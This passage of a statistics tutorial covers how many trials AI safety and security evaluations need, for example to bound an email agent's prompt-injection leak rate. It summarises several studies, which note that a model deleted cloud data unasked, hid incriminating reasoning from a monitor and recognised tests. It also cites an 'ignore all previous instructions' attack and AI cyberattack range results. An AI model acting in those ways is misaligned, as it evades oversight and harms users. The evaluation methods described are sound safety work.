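The smallest numbers in the 5-point column are too low to use, because the bell-curve approximation fails when events are rare. With no events in 16 trials, the one-sided upper bound is 17%, not 6%. Getting the upper bound below 6% requires 49 trials without an event.

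A margin of 5 points is also of little use for a rate near 1%, since it covers everything from no leaks at all to one email in 17. A margin relative to the rate makes more sense. If evaluators want an estimate within a share r of the true rate, then m = r · p, and the formula becomes

n = z² · (1 − p)/(p · r²)

To estimate a 1% rate to within half its value, they need about 1,520 trials. At 0.1%, they need about ten times as many. Multiplying both sides by p gives the number of events they should expect:

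n · p = z² · (1 − p)/r²

When p is small, estimating it to within ±50% of its value at 95% confidence takes about 15 events, ±20% takes 96, and ±10% takes 384. The relative precision of a rare rate therefore depends almost entirely on the number of events observed, however many trials that takes. With only 15 events, the ±50% margin is approximate. If 15 events occur in 1,522 trials, the observed rate is about 1% and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.55% to 1.6%.

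Researchers who study very rare failures plan the same way. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating such failures more efficiently, gives 100/P as the number of trials ordinary sampling needs for an event of probability P. That many trials should produce about 100 events and a relative margin of about ±20%. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an OpenAI test in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the o1 model's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. If the flags were correct, those 170 events give a relative margin of about ±15%.

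### Ruling out a rate

Often nobody needs an estimate. A company may only want to know that its email agent leaks in fewer than 1% of attacks. The simplest plan is to run n trials and pass the agent if none of them leaks. The number of trials comes from the equation behind the rule of three, solved for n at the limit p₀:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

A limit of 1% requires 299 trials, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also derives the second figure, for false alerts from a detector of AI-written text.

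This plan protects the company from an unsafe agent, but it can easily fail a safe one. An agent that leaks in 0.1% of attacks, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one leak in 299 trials. Allowing an event or two reduces that risk but takes more trials. With one event allowed, n must satisfy

(1 − p₀)^n + n · p₀ · (1 − p₀)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

which gives 473 trials for a limit of 1%. The three plans below all give an agent with a true rate of 1% at most a 5% chance of passing. They differ in how often they fail better agents.

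| Plan for "below 1%" | Fails an agent at 0.5% | Fails an agent at 0.1% | Fails an agent at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no events allowed | 78% | 26% | 3% |
| 473 trials, one event allowed | 68% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 628 trials, two events allowed | 61% | 3% | under 0.01% |

Evaluators have to choose the plan in advance. If they run 299 trials and extend the test to 473 after seeing one leak, an agent with a true leak rate of 1% has a 7.6% probability of passing instead of 5%.

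An agent whose true rate is half the limit (the 0.5% column) needs about 1,900 trials, with up to 12 events allowed, to have an 80% chance of passing. Failing the 299-trial test therefore doesn't show that an agent's rate is above 1%. For example, an agent that leaks once in 299 trials fails, but its observed rate is 0.33%, with a one-sided upper bound of about 1.6%.

The same formula gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. Evaluators need this number when they want to study the event itself. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examines how models respond when a tool fails at random, with failure rates from 20% down to 0.01%. The study ran 15 trials per condition at the highest rate, 30 at the next and 50 at each of the six lowest. At a 0.1% failure rate, 50 trials would produce 0.05 failures on average, and it would take 2,995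 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one. No tool failed in any of the 90 conditions at the three lowest rates, so 4,500 of the 10,350 trials in this phase of the study provided no data on how models respond to failures.

### Comparing two conditions

To find out whether a change in the agent or its defences makes a difference, evaluators need enough trials in both conditions. With equal numbers in each, the usual approximation is

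n per condition = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is 7.85. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials in each condition, while telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560. The first comparison needs more trials, even though its variances are much smaller, because the gap is only one percentage point. A one-point gap between 50% and 51% would take about 39,000 trials.

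The rarer successes are, the fewer trials it takes to detect a given gap in percentage points, but the more it takes to detect a given ratio. Security claims are usually about ratios ("the filter halves the leak rate"), so the number of trials they need grows quickly as successes become rarer. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens without revealing information through timing. In 2,000 outputs per model, they typically saw no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned version. That limits each rate to about 0.15% but doesn't show whether the training helped. Distinguishing the two rates took a few hundred thousand outputs in total.

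Small gaps near the top of the scale have the same problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that includes this power calculation and uses it to reanalyse published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-4o, but the gap was not statistically significant after correction for the 36 comparisons among nine models. By the formula above, an unpaired test needs about 23,000 questions per model to detect a gap that size when scores are near 90%, and correcting for 36 comparisons roughly doubles that number.

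Evaluators can often do better by running both agents on the same scenarios. McNemar's test then uses only the discordant pairs, the scenarios in which one agent failed and the other did not. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, gives the smallest difference such a test can detect with 80% power:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(d/n)

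where d is the share of scenarios on which the two agents differ. With 1,000 scenarios, the test can detect a difference of 2 points if the agents differ on 5% of them and 4 points if they differ on 20%.

The total number of pairs can be misleading when few are discordant, meaning that their two outcomes differ. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, originally planned 30 pairs of prompts for its refusal test. A power calculation showed that 30 pairs could reveal only flagrant one-sidedness, so the number was raised to 50. Even then, detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 discordant pairs, so 60% of the 50 would have to be discordant.

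### Distance from the decision threshold

Five successful attacks in five trials exclude success rates below 55% with 95% confidence. If a company blocks any agent that obeys a hidden instruction more than 10% of the time, five such results for that attack are enough to justify blocking the agent. The company would make the same decision whether the true rate was 70% or 99%.

If c is the threshold and p the true rate, the number of trials for a one-sided test with 80% power is roughly

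n = [(1.645 · √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))/(p − c)]²

With a threshold of 10%, an attack that succeeds 40% of the time needs about 10 trials, one that succeeds 20% of the time needs about 70, and one that succeeds 12% of the time needs about 1,470. The 40% attack needs far fewer trials than the 12% attack, even though its variance is more than twice as large, because the gap between the success rate p and the threshold c is squared in the denominator.

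A claim that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time is hard to support because the true rate can't be more than one point below the threshold, even though the variance at 1% is only about a twenty-fifth of its value at 50%. Even an agent that resists every attack needs 299 trials to support the claim at 95% confidence. A near-certain attack's success rate can be 80 or 90 points above the threshold, so a handful of trials is enough unless the claim itself is extreme. The claim that an attack "nearly always works" takes 29 successes in 29 trials if it means more than 90%, and 299 in 299 if it means more than 99%.

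*ZeroGate* (2026) checks AI agents' actions before they run. It allowed none of the 1,360 actions it should have stopped (95% Wilson upper limit 0.28%) and stopped none of the 100 it should have allowed (upper limit 3.7%). If a wrongly allowed action can cause a breach and a wrongly stopped one only an interruption, the tolerable rate is much lower for the first error, so it was right to use the larger sample to test for that error.

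In tests of general ability, too, the number of tasks needed depends on how large a score difference has to be to count. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed comparisons between agents to find how many tasks are enough to reach the same conclusion. When any difference counted, AppWorld and tau-bench needed only a small part of their tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, needed nearly all of them, and for the related SWE-bench Lite even 95% of the tasks were not enough. These numbers changed when agents had to differ by at least 5 or 10 points, so a fixed fraction, such as half the tasks, doesn't work as a general rule.

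### Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

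The completion rate doubled from three in ten to six in ten, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better at this range. The exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both had the same true rate, chance alone would divide nine completions at least this unevenly 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, two groups of ten would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in eight. The power formula gives 40 attempts per checkpoint to detect that difference, and Fisher's test needs somewhat more.

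AISI also had evidence from a second range, Cooling Tower, that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because the p-value would be 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint had also made ten attempts.

Ten attempts were plenty to establish whether a model can carry out the whole attack. A single genuine completion proves that it can, and three in ten give a one-sided lower bound of 8.7% on the success rate. An organisation that treats any completion as a reason to strengthen its defences did not need to wait for the second result.

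Thirty more attempts per checkpoint would take a lot of compute, because AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, more than 200 times the average for a run in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests. Partial progress, which AISI also records, provides information with less compute. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Such averages can reveal a difference between two models even if neither ever reaches the end.

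AISI uses its collection of shorter cyber tasks to estimate how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. With so few failures, AISI could not determine where reliability begins to drop, and the upper error bars became very wide. Harder tasks would produce the failures needed for the estimate, while repeating the same six would add little.

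### Severe flags in 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol has thousands of times as many trials, but its main result still depends on about a hundred events. The comparison uses deployment simulation, which OpenAI describes as replaying past conversations with a new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* because most safety tests cover too few situations, don't resemble real use and are easy for models to recognise as tests.

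For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had both models write a new final turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor rated each turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

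Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). OpenAI's safety overview mentions the 54,000 tasks and "roughly half as many flags", but not the two counts. The counts determine how precise that ratio is. For rare events and equal numbers of trials, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the two event counts. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula. With 34 and 73, the standard error is 0.208, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.31 to 0.70. Astra's severe flags fell by 53%, but the data are compatible with a true reduction of anything from 30% to 69%. The same two counts from 20,000 tasks or from a million would give nearly the same interval.

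The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If both models were equally prone to severe flags, each of the 107 flags would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur in about 2 of every 10,000 studies. This calculation treats the two sets of flags as independent, although both models did the same tasks. If both models were flagged on some of the same tasks, a paired test would exclude those tasks and give stronger evidence, because the same difference of 39 would come from fewer flags.

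Astra received a severity 1 or 2 flag on 13.62% of 54,218 tasks, which is more than 7,000 events. Precision depends on the number of events, so its rate of mild flags is known to within about 2% of its value, but its much lower rate of severe flags only to within about 34%.

Raw counts are comparable only if both models had the same number of opportunities to do something wrong. If Sol had worked through twice as many tasks as Astra, its 73 flags would have meant almost the same rate as Astra's 34. Each model wrote one final turn per task, so they had the same number of opportunities if we count by task. They may still have differed in the number of actions they took, because one turn can contain many tool calls, and a model that takes more steps has more chances to overreach.

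The monitor may also have caught a smaller share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's. It judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. For this to explain the whole difference, a monitor that caught 80% of Sol's severe actions would have to have caught only 37% of Astra's. Astra's reasoning also more often showed awareness of being tested, on 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

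Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level that indicates a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such flags is about 1 in 18,000 tasks for each model. Zero flags for both models provide no evidence that Astra is better than Sol in this respect.

### Planning a test

A plan should start from a claim that the results could contradict, such as "the filtered email agent leaks the contract in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks." Such a claim provides a basis for choosing the number of trials, which a general question like "How secure is the filtered email agent?" does not.

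The threshold in that claim should depend on the consequences of a leak. The company in the example receives 5,000 malicious emails a year, so if it can tolerate at most five leaks a year, the threshold is 0.1%. For the unfiltered agent, the company only has to decide whether a filter is necessary, and a leak rate above 10% would show that it is.

Evaluators then run a pilot of about 20 trials per condition to test the leak-detection script, measure the cost of a trial and get a rough estimate of the leak rates. With the filter off, eight leaks in 20 trials give a one-sided lower bound of 21.7%. That condition needs no more trials if the evaluators had planned to decide at that point. With the filter on, no leaks in 20 trials give an upper bound of 13.9%, far above the limit of 0.1%.

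Pilot results are too imprecise to put straight into a sample-size formula. Two leaks in 20 trials suggest a rate of 10%, but the exact interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the cautious choice is the end of the interval nearer 50%, here 31.7%, which raises the number of trials needed from 139 to 333. For a margin of half the rate, the cautious choice is the low end, 1.2%, which raises the number from 139 to about 1,200.

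If the evaluators allow no leaks, supporting the 0.1% limit takes 2,995 trials, or about $5,500 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $1.84 per run. An agent with a true leak rate of 0.01% would fail that test 26% of the time. Allowing one leak reduces that chance to 8%, but raises the count to 4,742 trials and the cost to about $8,700. If the company can afford only 500 trials, it should weaken the claim before the test starts, because 500 trials without a leak support a limit no lower than 0.6%. *Qistas* includes a similar rule in its analysis software. For a subgroup with fewer than 25 pairs, the software reports an interval and a note that the sample is insufficient, but no significance test.

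Some trials will crash or time out, so the plan also needs spare trials. If 5% of the 4,742 trials fail to finish, 4,505 remain, and one leak among them gives an upper bound of 0.105%, just over the limit. Starting with 4,992 trials would cover the expected loss. *ZeroGate* keeps trials with errors in its denominators, reports their number separately and never counts them as correct refusals. A crashed run is weaker evidence for an upper bound on leaks than a completed one, because the agent might have leaked the contract if the run had continued. The evaluators should also read the transcripts of crashed runs before replacing them. If the agent tends to time out while trying to send the contract, replacing those runs unread would remove the events the test is meant to count.

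## Repeated runs and separate scenarios

The 4,742 trials in the plan above could be 4,742 different malicious emails or 20 emails run about 237 times each. The formulas so far give the same answer for both. But an agent that obeyed the fake invoice last time will probably obey it again, so repeating an email adds less information than testing a new one.

### Within-scenario correlation and the design effect

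Suppose the evaluators run 20 email scenarios 50 times each. Scenario j has its own success rate p_j, and the 20 scenarios are a random sample from all the attacks the evaluators want to make a claim about. Write μ for the average rate over all those attacks. One run of a randomly chosen scenario has the usual variance μ(1 − μ), which splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = B + W

B is the variance of p_j between scenarios. W is the average of p_j(1 − p_j), the variance between repeated runs of the same scenario. The within-scenario correlation, also called the intraclass correlation, is the share that comes from differences between scenarios:

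ρ = B/(B + W)

ρ is 0 if every scenario has the same success rate, and 1 if each scenario either always succeeds or never does. If half the scenarios succeed 85% of the time and the other half 15%, ρ is about 0.5.

With m runs of each of S scenarios, every run has correlation ρ with the m − 1 other runs of its scenario and none with the rest. The variance of the overall success rate is therefore

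μ(1 − μ)/(S · m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 39 independent trials. At an overall rate of 50%, the standard error is 8 points, compared with 1.6 points from the binomial formula for 1,000 trials.

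| Runs of each of 20 scenarios | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 71 | 33 | 22 |
| 10 | 105 | 36 | 22 |
| 50 | 169 | 39 | 22 |
| No limit | 200 | 40 | 22 |

The maximum in the last row is S/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the first ten runs of each scenario provide most of that maximum, and the next 40 runs of each add the equivalent of three independent trials in total.

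All this concerns claims about attacks beyond the 20 tested. For a claim about those 20 emails alone, differences between scenarios add no uncertainty.

Repeated runs of an agent on the same task can be highly correlated. AISI ran several models ten times on each of GAIA's general assistant tasks, and Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report in *HiBayES* that on most tasks a model passed every time or failed every time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates a correlation of 39.4% from repeated agent runs, but its groups are cells within a task, so the figure doesn't apply to attack scenarios. It also removes the differences between task averages before pooling, because they would otherwise inflate the correlation. Likewise, a test that mixes trivial injections with hopeless ones will have a higher ρ than a test of injections of similar difficulty.

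To estimate ρ, evaluators need at least two runs of each scenario. The variance among runs of the same scenario gives W. The variance among the scenario averages gives B, after subtracting W/m for the noise left in each average. As Mustahsan and colleagues note, more tasks improve the estimate of between-task variance, and more runs per task improve the estimate of within-task variance. Fifty runs of each of 20 scenarios therefore give a precise estimate of W but a poor estimate of B. If the estimate of ρ is 0.5, the usual 95% interval (which assumes that scenario rates follow a bell curve) runs from about 0.36 to 0.68, so the effective sample size could be anywhere from 29 to 54.

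### When another scenario is worth more than another repeat

The same variance can also be written as

B/S + W/(S · m)

Adding scenarios is the only way to reduce the first term. The second term depends on the total number of runs, S · m, not on how they are divided among scenarios. For a fixed number of runs, evaluators therefore get the best estimate of the average rate by using as many scenarios as possible, with one run each. If the scenarios already exist, evaluators should run all of them once before repeating any, unless they need repeats for another purpose, such as estimating ρ.

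Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this decomposition to language-model testing and used it to decide when to stop repeating runs. Once W/m is much smaller than B, further repeats barely change the standard error. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

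Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. At temperature 0, a model that would have answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time answers it correctly every time, and one at 40% never does. In the same example, W falls to zero, so repeating runs no longer helps, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, apply Miller's condition to a public collection of more than 70 tests. They run 100 randomly chosen items ten times each, calculate the two variances and use them to choose the number of repeats. However, the variance of the ten-run averages still includes a tenth of W. At ρ = 0.1, this nearly doubles the apparent value of B, which makes repeats look less useful than they are.

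The advice to run everything once changes when scenarios are expensive to build. Someone has to write the email, set up the mailbox and check that the script recognises a leak. Let c_s be the cost of building a scenario and c_r the cost of a run, so that the test costs S(c_s + m · c_r). For a given budget, the variance is smallest when the product

(B + W/m)(c_s + m · c_r)

is smallest. Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m: B · c_r · m, which grows with it, and W · c_s/m, which shrinks. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, which gives

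m = √[(W/B) · (c_s/c_r)] = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) · (c_s/c_r)]

Suppose a scenario costs $100 to build and each run costs $1.84. The number of runs per scenario that gives the largest effective sample size for a fixed budget depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is about 22 at ρ = 0.1, 7 at ρ = 0.5, and 2 or 3 at ρ = 0.9. Twenty scenarios with 50 runs each cost $3,840 and, at ρ = 0.5, their 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 39. The same budget covers 34 scenarios with seven runs each, and those 238 runs have an effective sample size of about 60.

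### No successes in 1,000 runs of 20 scenarios

If the filtered email agent leaks nothing in 1,000 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its leak rate. That bound is valid for the average rate over the 20 scenarios tested, but it can be far too low for email attacks in general.

Suppose the agent always obeys one particular wording, which appears in 5% of possible attack emails, and never obeys any other. The true success rate is 5%. A random set of 20 scenarios has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no email with that wording. No attack would then succeed in any of the 1,000 runs, and the reported upper bound would be 0.3%, about one-seventeenth of the true rate.

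Evaluators can get a safe bound by counting scenarios. The first run of each scenario gives 20 independent trials, and 0 of 20 has an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.9%, whatever the value of ρ. The other 980 runs can lower that bound only if the evaluators know something about how scenarios differ. The table gives the bound at several correlations, calculated in two ways. The first method uses the effective sample size in the exact formula for no events. The second assumes that the scenario rates follow a Beta distribution and finds the average rate at which the chance of all 1,000 runs being clean is 5%.

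| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound with Beta-distributed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The two methods disagree because the design effect describes only variance, while the chance of seeing no successes depends on the whole distribution of scenario rates. Under a Beta distribution, many scenarios have a small chance of success, and 50 runs will often produce a success in one of them. If some scenarios are immune and the rest succeed about half the time, the bound at ρ = 0.5 is 7.5%, more than twice the Beta figure.

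A result with no successes can't show which row applies, because the estimates of B and W are both zero and ρ is undefined. Miller's condition for stopping repeats doesn't help either, since it compares the same two estimates.

### Clustered standard errors

When there are some successes, the simplest correction is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences that Miller recommended for tests whose questions come in related groups. It needs no separate estimate of ρ. For each scenario, take the number of successes and subtract the number expected at the overall rate. Square these differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by the total number of runs:

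SE = √[Σ (x_j − m · p̂)²]/(S · m)

where x_j is the number of successes in scenario j. If successes pile up in a few scenarios, the differences are large. If runs of the same scenario are unrelated, the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the difference was only 10%. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as separate observations.

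Suppose that in the email test one scenario succeeds in 50 of 50 runs, another succeeds in 10 of 50, and the other 18 never succeed. The overall rate is 6%. The ordinary standard error is 0.75 points, which gives an interval from 4.5% to 7.5%. The clustered standard error is 4.9 points, which gives an interval from −3.6% to 15.6%. The wider interval better reflects how little 20 scenarios can establish, but it includes impossible values, as the textbook interval does at 1 of 20.

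A more serious failure occurs if the evaluators never thought of the scenario that always succeeds. The other 19 scenarios have a success rate of 1.1%. Without the missing scenario, the upper limit of the clustered interval falls from 15.6% to 3.1%, about half of the earlier estimate of the success rate. The formula can only measure differences between scenarios in the sample, and a small sample is most likely to miss those caused by rare vulnerabilities. If none of the scenarios succeeds, the clustered standard error is zero.

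Luettgau and colleagues object more broadly that Miller's approach relies on the central limit theorem, while expensive agent tests may have fewer than 20 or 30 data points. For clustered errors, the number of scenarios has to be large, so a thousand runs of a few scenarios don't answer the objection.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a separate scenario. Two fake invoices that differ only in the supplier's name probably belong to the same scenario, while an invoice and a meeting invitation probably don't. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers the groups from the similarity of the prompts' text, and its results were close to those of a model given the true groups. But Rahman and Kim found that a small change of wording can turn a failed injection into one that works every time, so similar text is an imperfect guide to grouping attacks.

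### Resampling attacker goals and user contexts

Attack tests often combine a list of attacker goals with a list of user tasks, so each case belongs to two groups. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and writes no text. Their 510 cases combine 30 attacker goals with 17 user contexts. Cases that share a goal may succeed together, and so may cases that share a context, so clustering by only one of these would miss the correlation within the other.

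They used a two-way bootstrap. Each round draws 30 goals at random from the 30, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws 17 contexts from the 17 in the same way. Each case is weighted by the number of times its goal was drawn multiplied by the number of times its context was drawn. Each round gives a success rate over the weighted cases, and the middle 95% of the rates from 10,000 rounds is the confidence interval.

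Before the attack was optimised, nine of the 510 cases (1.8%) succeeded. A case counted as a success if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of five fresh calls. Treating the cases as independent gives a Wilson interval from 0.9% to 3.3%. The two-way interval runs from 0.0% to 6.3%.

All nine successes came from one attacker goal, which involved dispatching emergency services. It succeeded in nine of its 17 contexts, while the other 29 goals had no successes in 493 cases. Drawing 30 goals at random with replacement leaves out the emergency goal 36% of the time. Those rounds all have a success rate of zero, so the interval starts at zero. Rounds that draw the emergency goal three or four times produce the upper end. After the attacker had made 24 further attempts per case, guided by Jev's reported probabilities, 18 cases succeeded (3.5%), with an interval from 0.0% to 10.0%. Fourteen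 of those used the emergency goal, and the other four shared one context. Two-way resampling is designed to account for this clustering by goal and by context.

Repeated runs of the same case added little information. In a related experiment, the plain attack succeeded in 51 of 2,550 calls, with five calls for each case. Eleven cases had three or more successes, compared with about 0.04 expected if the successes had fallen at random.

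Two other versions of the attack, both of which told the model to ignore all previous instructions, succeeded in 0 of 2,550 calls. The bootstrap interval again has zero width. The exact one-sided bound depends on what the evaluators count:

| Unit counted | Number | Upper bound with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,550 | 0.12% |
| Cases | 510 | 0.59% |
| Attacker goals | 30 | 9.5% |
| User contexts | 17 | 16.2% |

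The first row describes these goals and contexts. The bound for a new attacker goal in the same contexts is 9.5%. The plain attack's successes suggest that goals do differ that much.

Resampling is also unreliable when there are few groups, even if there are some successes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, based on simulations, and the accompanying software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15. Wu and Lim have 510 cases, but they resample only 30 and 17 units. Their upper limit of 6.3% depends on a single vulnerable goal, and a different set of 30 goals might have included no vulnerable ones, or three.

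### Hierarchical models

HiBayES, the framework that Luettgau and colleagues built at AISI, models the differences between scenarios directly. For data like GAIA's, where most tasks always pass or always fail, they recommend a Beta-Binomial model. In its simplest form, with x_j successes in m runs of scenario j, it is

x_j ~ Binomial(m, θ_j), with θ_j ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here θ_j is the rate for scenario j, p is the average rate and φ controls how similar the scenarios are. The within-scenario correlation is 1/(φ + 1), so φ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.5. The model estimates p, φ and all the scenario rates together, starting from priors. On GAIA it predicted the data better than a binomial version. Buran and Čadek found the same in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* on a mathematics competition and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents.

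Fitting all the scenarios in one model bases each scenario's estimate partly on results from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. If p is 5% and φ is 4, a scenario with two successes in five runs gets an estimate of 24%, well below its observed 40%, because five runs are weak evidence that it differs so much from the rest. With 20 successes in 50 runs, also 40%, the estimate is 37%. Evaluators can add terms for attacker goals, user contexts or models. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a similar hierarchy, with repeats inside items and items inside groups, to decide when a test can end.

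*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared these models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, the bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper's models are part of the HiBayES package, so the comparison isn't an independent test of the framework.

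When there are few scenarios, stable estimates depend partly on the priors, and when there are no successes, they depend mostly on the priors. In one HiBayES example, on coding and reasoning tests, the prior for the overall rate is centred at 50%. On the model's log-odds scale, a rate of 1% is about four standard deviations below that centre. This prior may suit a coding test, but it would pull the estimated success rate upward for a well-defended agent. In the GAIA example, the prior for φ gives values below 1 a probability of only about 10%, although other terms in that model also let tasks differ. For the email agent with no leaks in 1,000 runs, changing φ from 9 to 1 raises the upper bound in the Beta column above from about 0.9% to 3.3%, and the data give little basis for choosing between the two values. Luettgau and colleagues answer the usual complaint that priors are subjective by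 saying that theirs are written down for others to criticise. They also recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting the model, which would expose the problem with the prior centred at 50%.

Evaluators could instead estimate φ from the unfiltered agent, which leaks often enough to show how much scenarios differ. But a filter may change how successes are spread across scenarios as well as how often they occur. If it blocks every wording except one that still works every time, the remaining successes all come from the same few scenarios, and ρ is close to 1 however low it was without the filter.

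## Moving trials towards uncertain conditions and stopping early

Evaluators can run a test in stages and use the early results to decide which conditions get the remaining trials, or whether to run those trials at all. Both methods can save a lot of compute. They work worst where the unwanted action is rare, because a condition where it has not yet occurred looks as if it needs no more trials.

### Neyman allocation

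Suppose evaluators have N trials to divide among K conditions and want the sum of the variances of the estimated rates to be as small as possible. A single trial in condition i has standard deviation σ_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)), so n_i trials give an estimate with variance σ_i²/n_i. One extra trial lowers that variance by about σ_i²/n_i². If the reduction were larger in one condition than in another, moving a trial there would lower the total. At the best allocation, σ_i/n_i is therefore the same in every condition, which gives

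n_i = N · σ_i/(σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_K)

Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1934, gives each condition trials in proportion to its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.4 at 20% or 80%, and 0.1 at 1% or 99%, so a condition at 50% gets about five times as many trials as one at 1%.

Suppose attacks on the email agent succeed 50% of the time with the filter off and 1% of the time with it on, and the evaluators can run 1,000 trials. The last column of the table shows a different objective, explained below.

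| | Equal split | Neyman allocation | Smallest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials, filter off (50%) | 500 | 834 | 91 |
| Trials, filter on (1%) | 500 | 166 | 909 |
| Standard error, filter off | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Standard error, filter on | 0.44 points | 0.77 points | 0.33 points |
| Chance of no successes, filter on | 0.7% | 19% | 0.01% |

Neyman allocation lowers the sum of the variances by 31% compared with an equal split, but all of the gain is in the unfiltered condition, where it isn't needed. The filtered agent gets fewer trials, so its expected number of successes falls from 5 to 1.7.

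This follows from measuring error in percentage points. If the evaluators care instead about error relative to each rate, they should minimise the sum of σ_i²/(p_i² · n_i) by allocating trials in proportion to √((1 − p_i)/p_i). That value is 9.95 for the filtered agent and 1 for the unfiltered one, so the filtered agent now gets 909 of the 1,000 trials.

Neyman allocation also gains little when all the rates are mid-range. For two conditions at 20% and 50%, it lowers the sum of the variances by at most 1.2%. Large gains require some conditions with rates near 0% or 100%, where early results are least informative.

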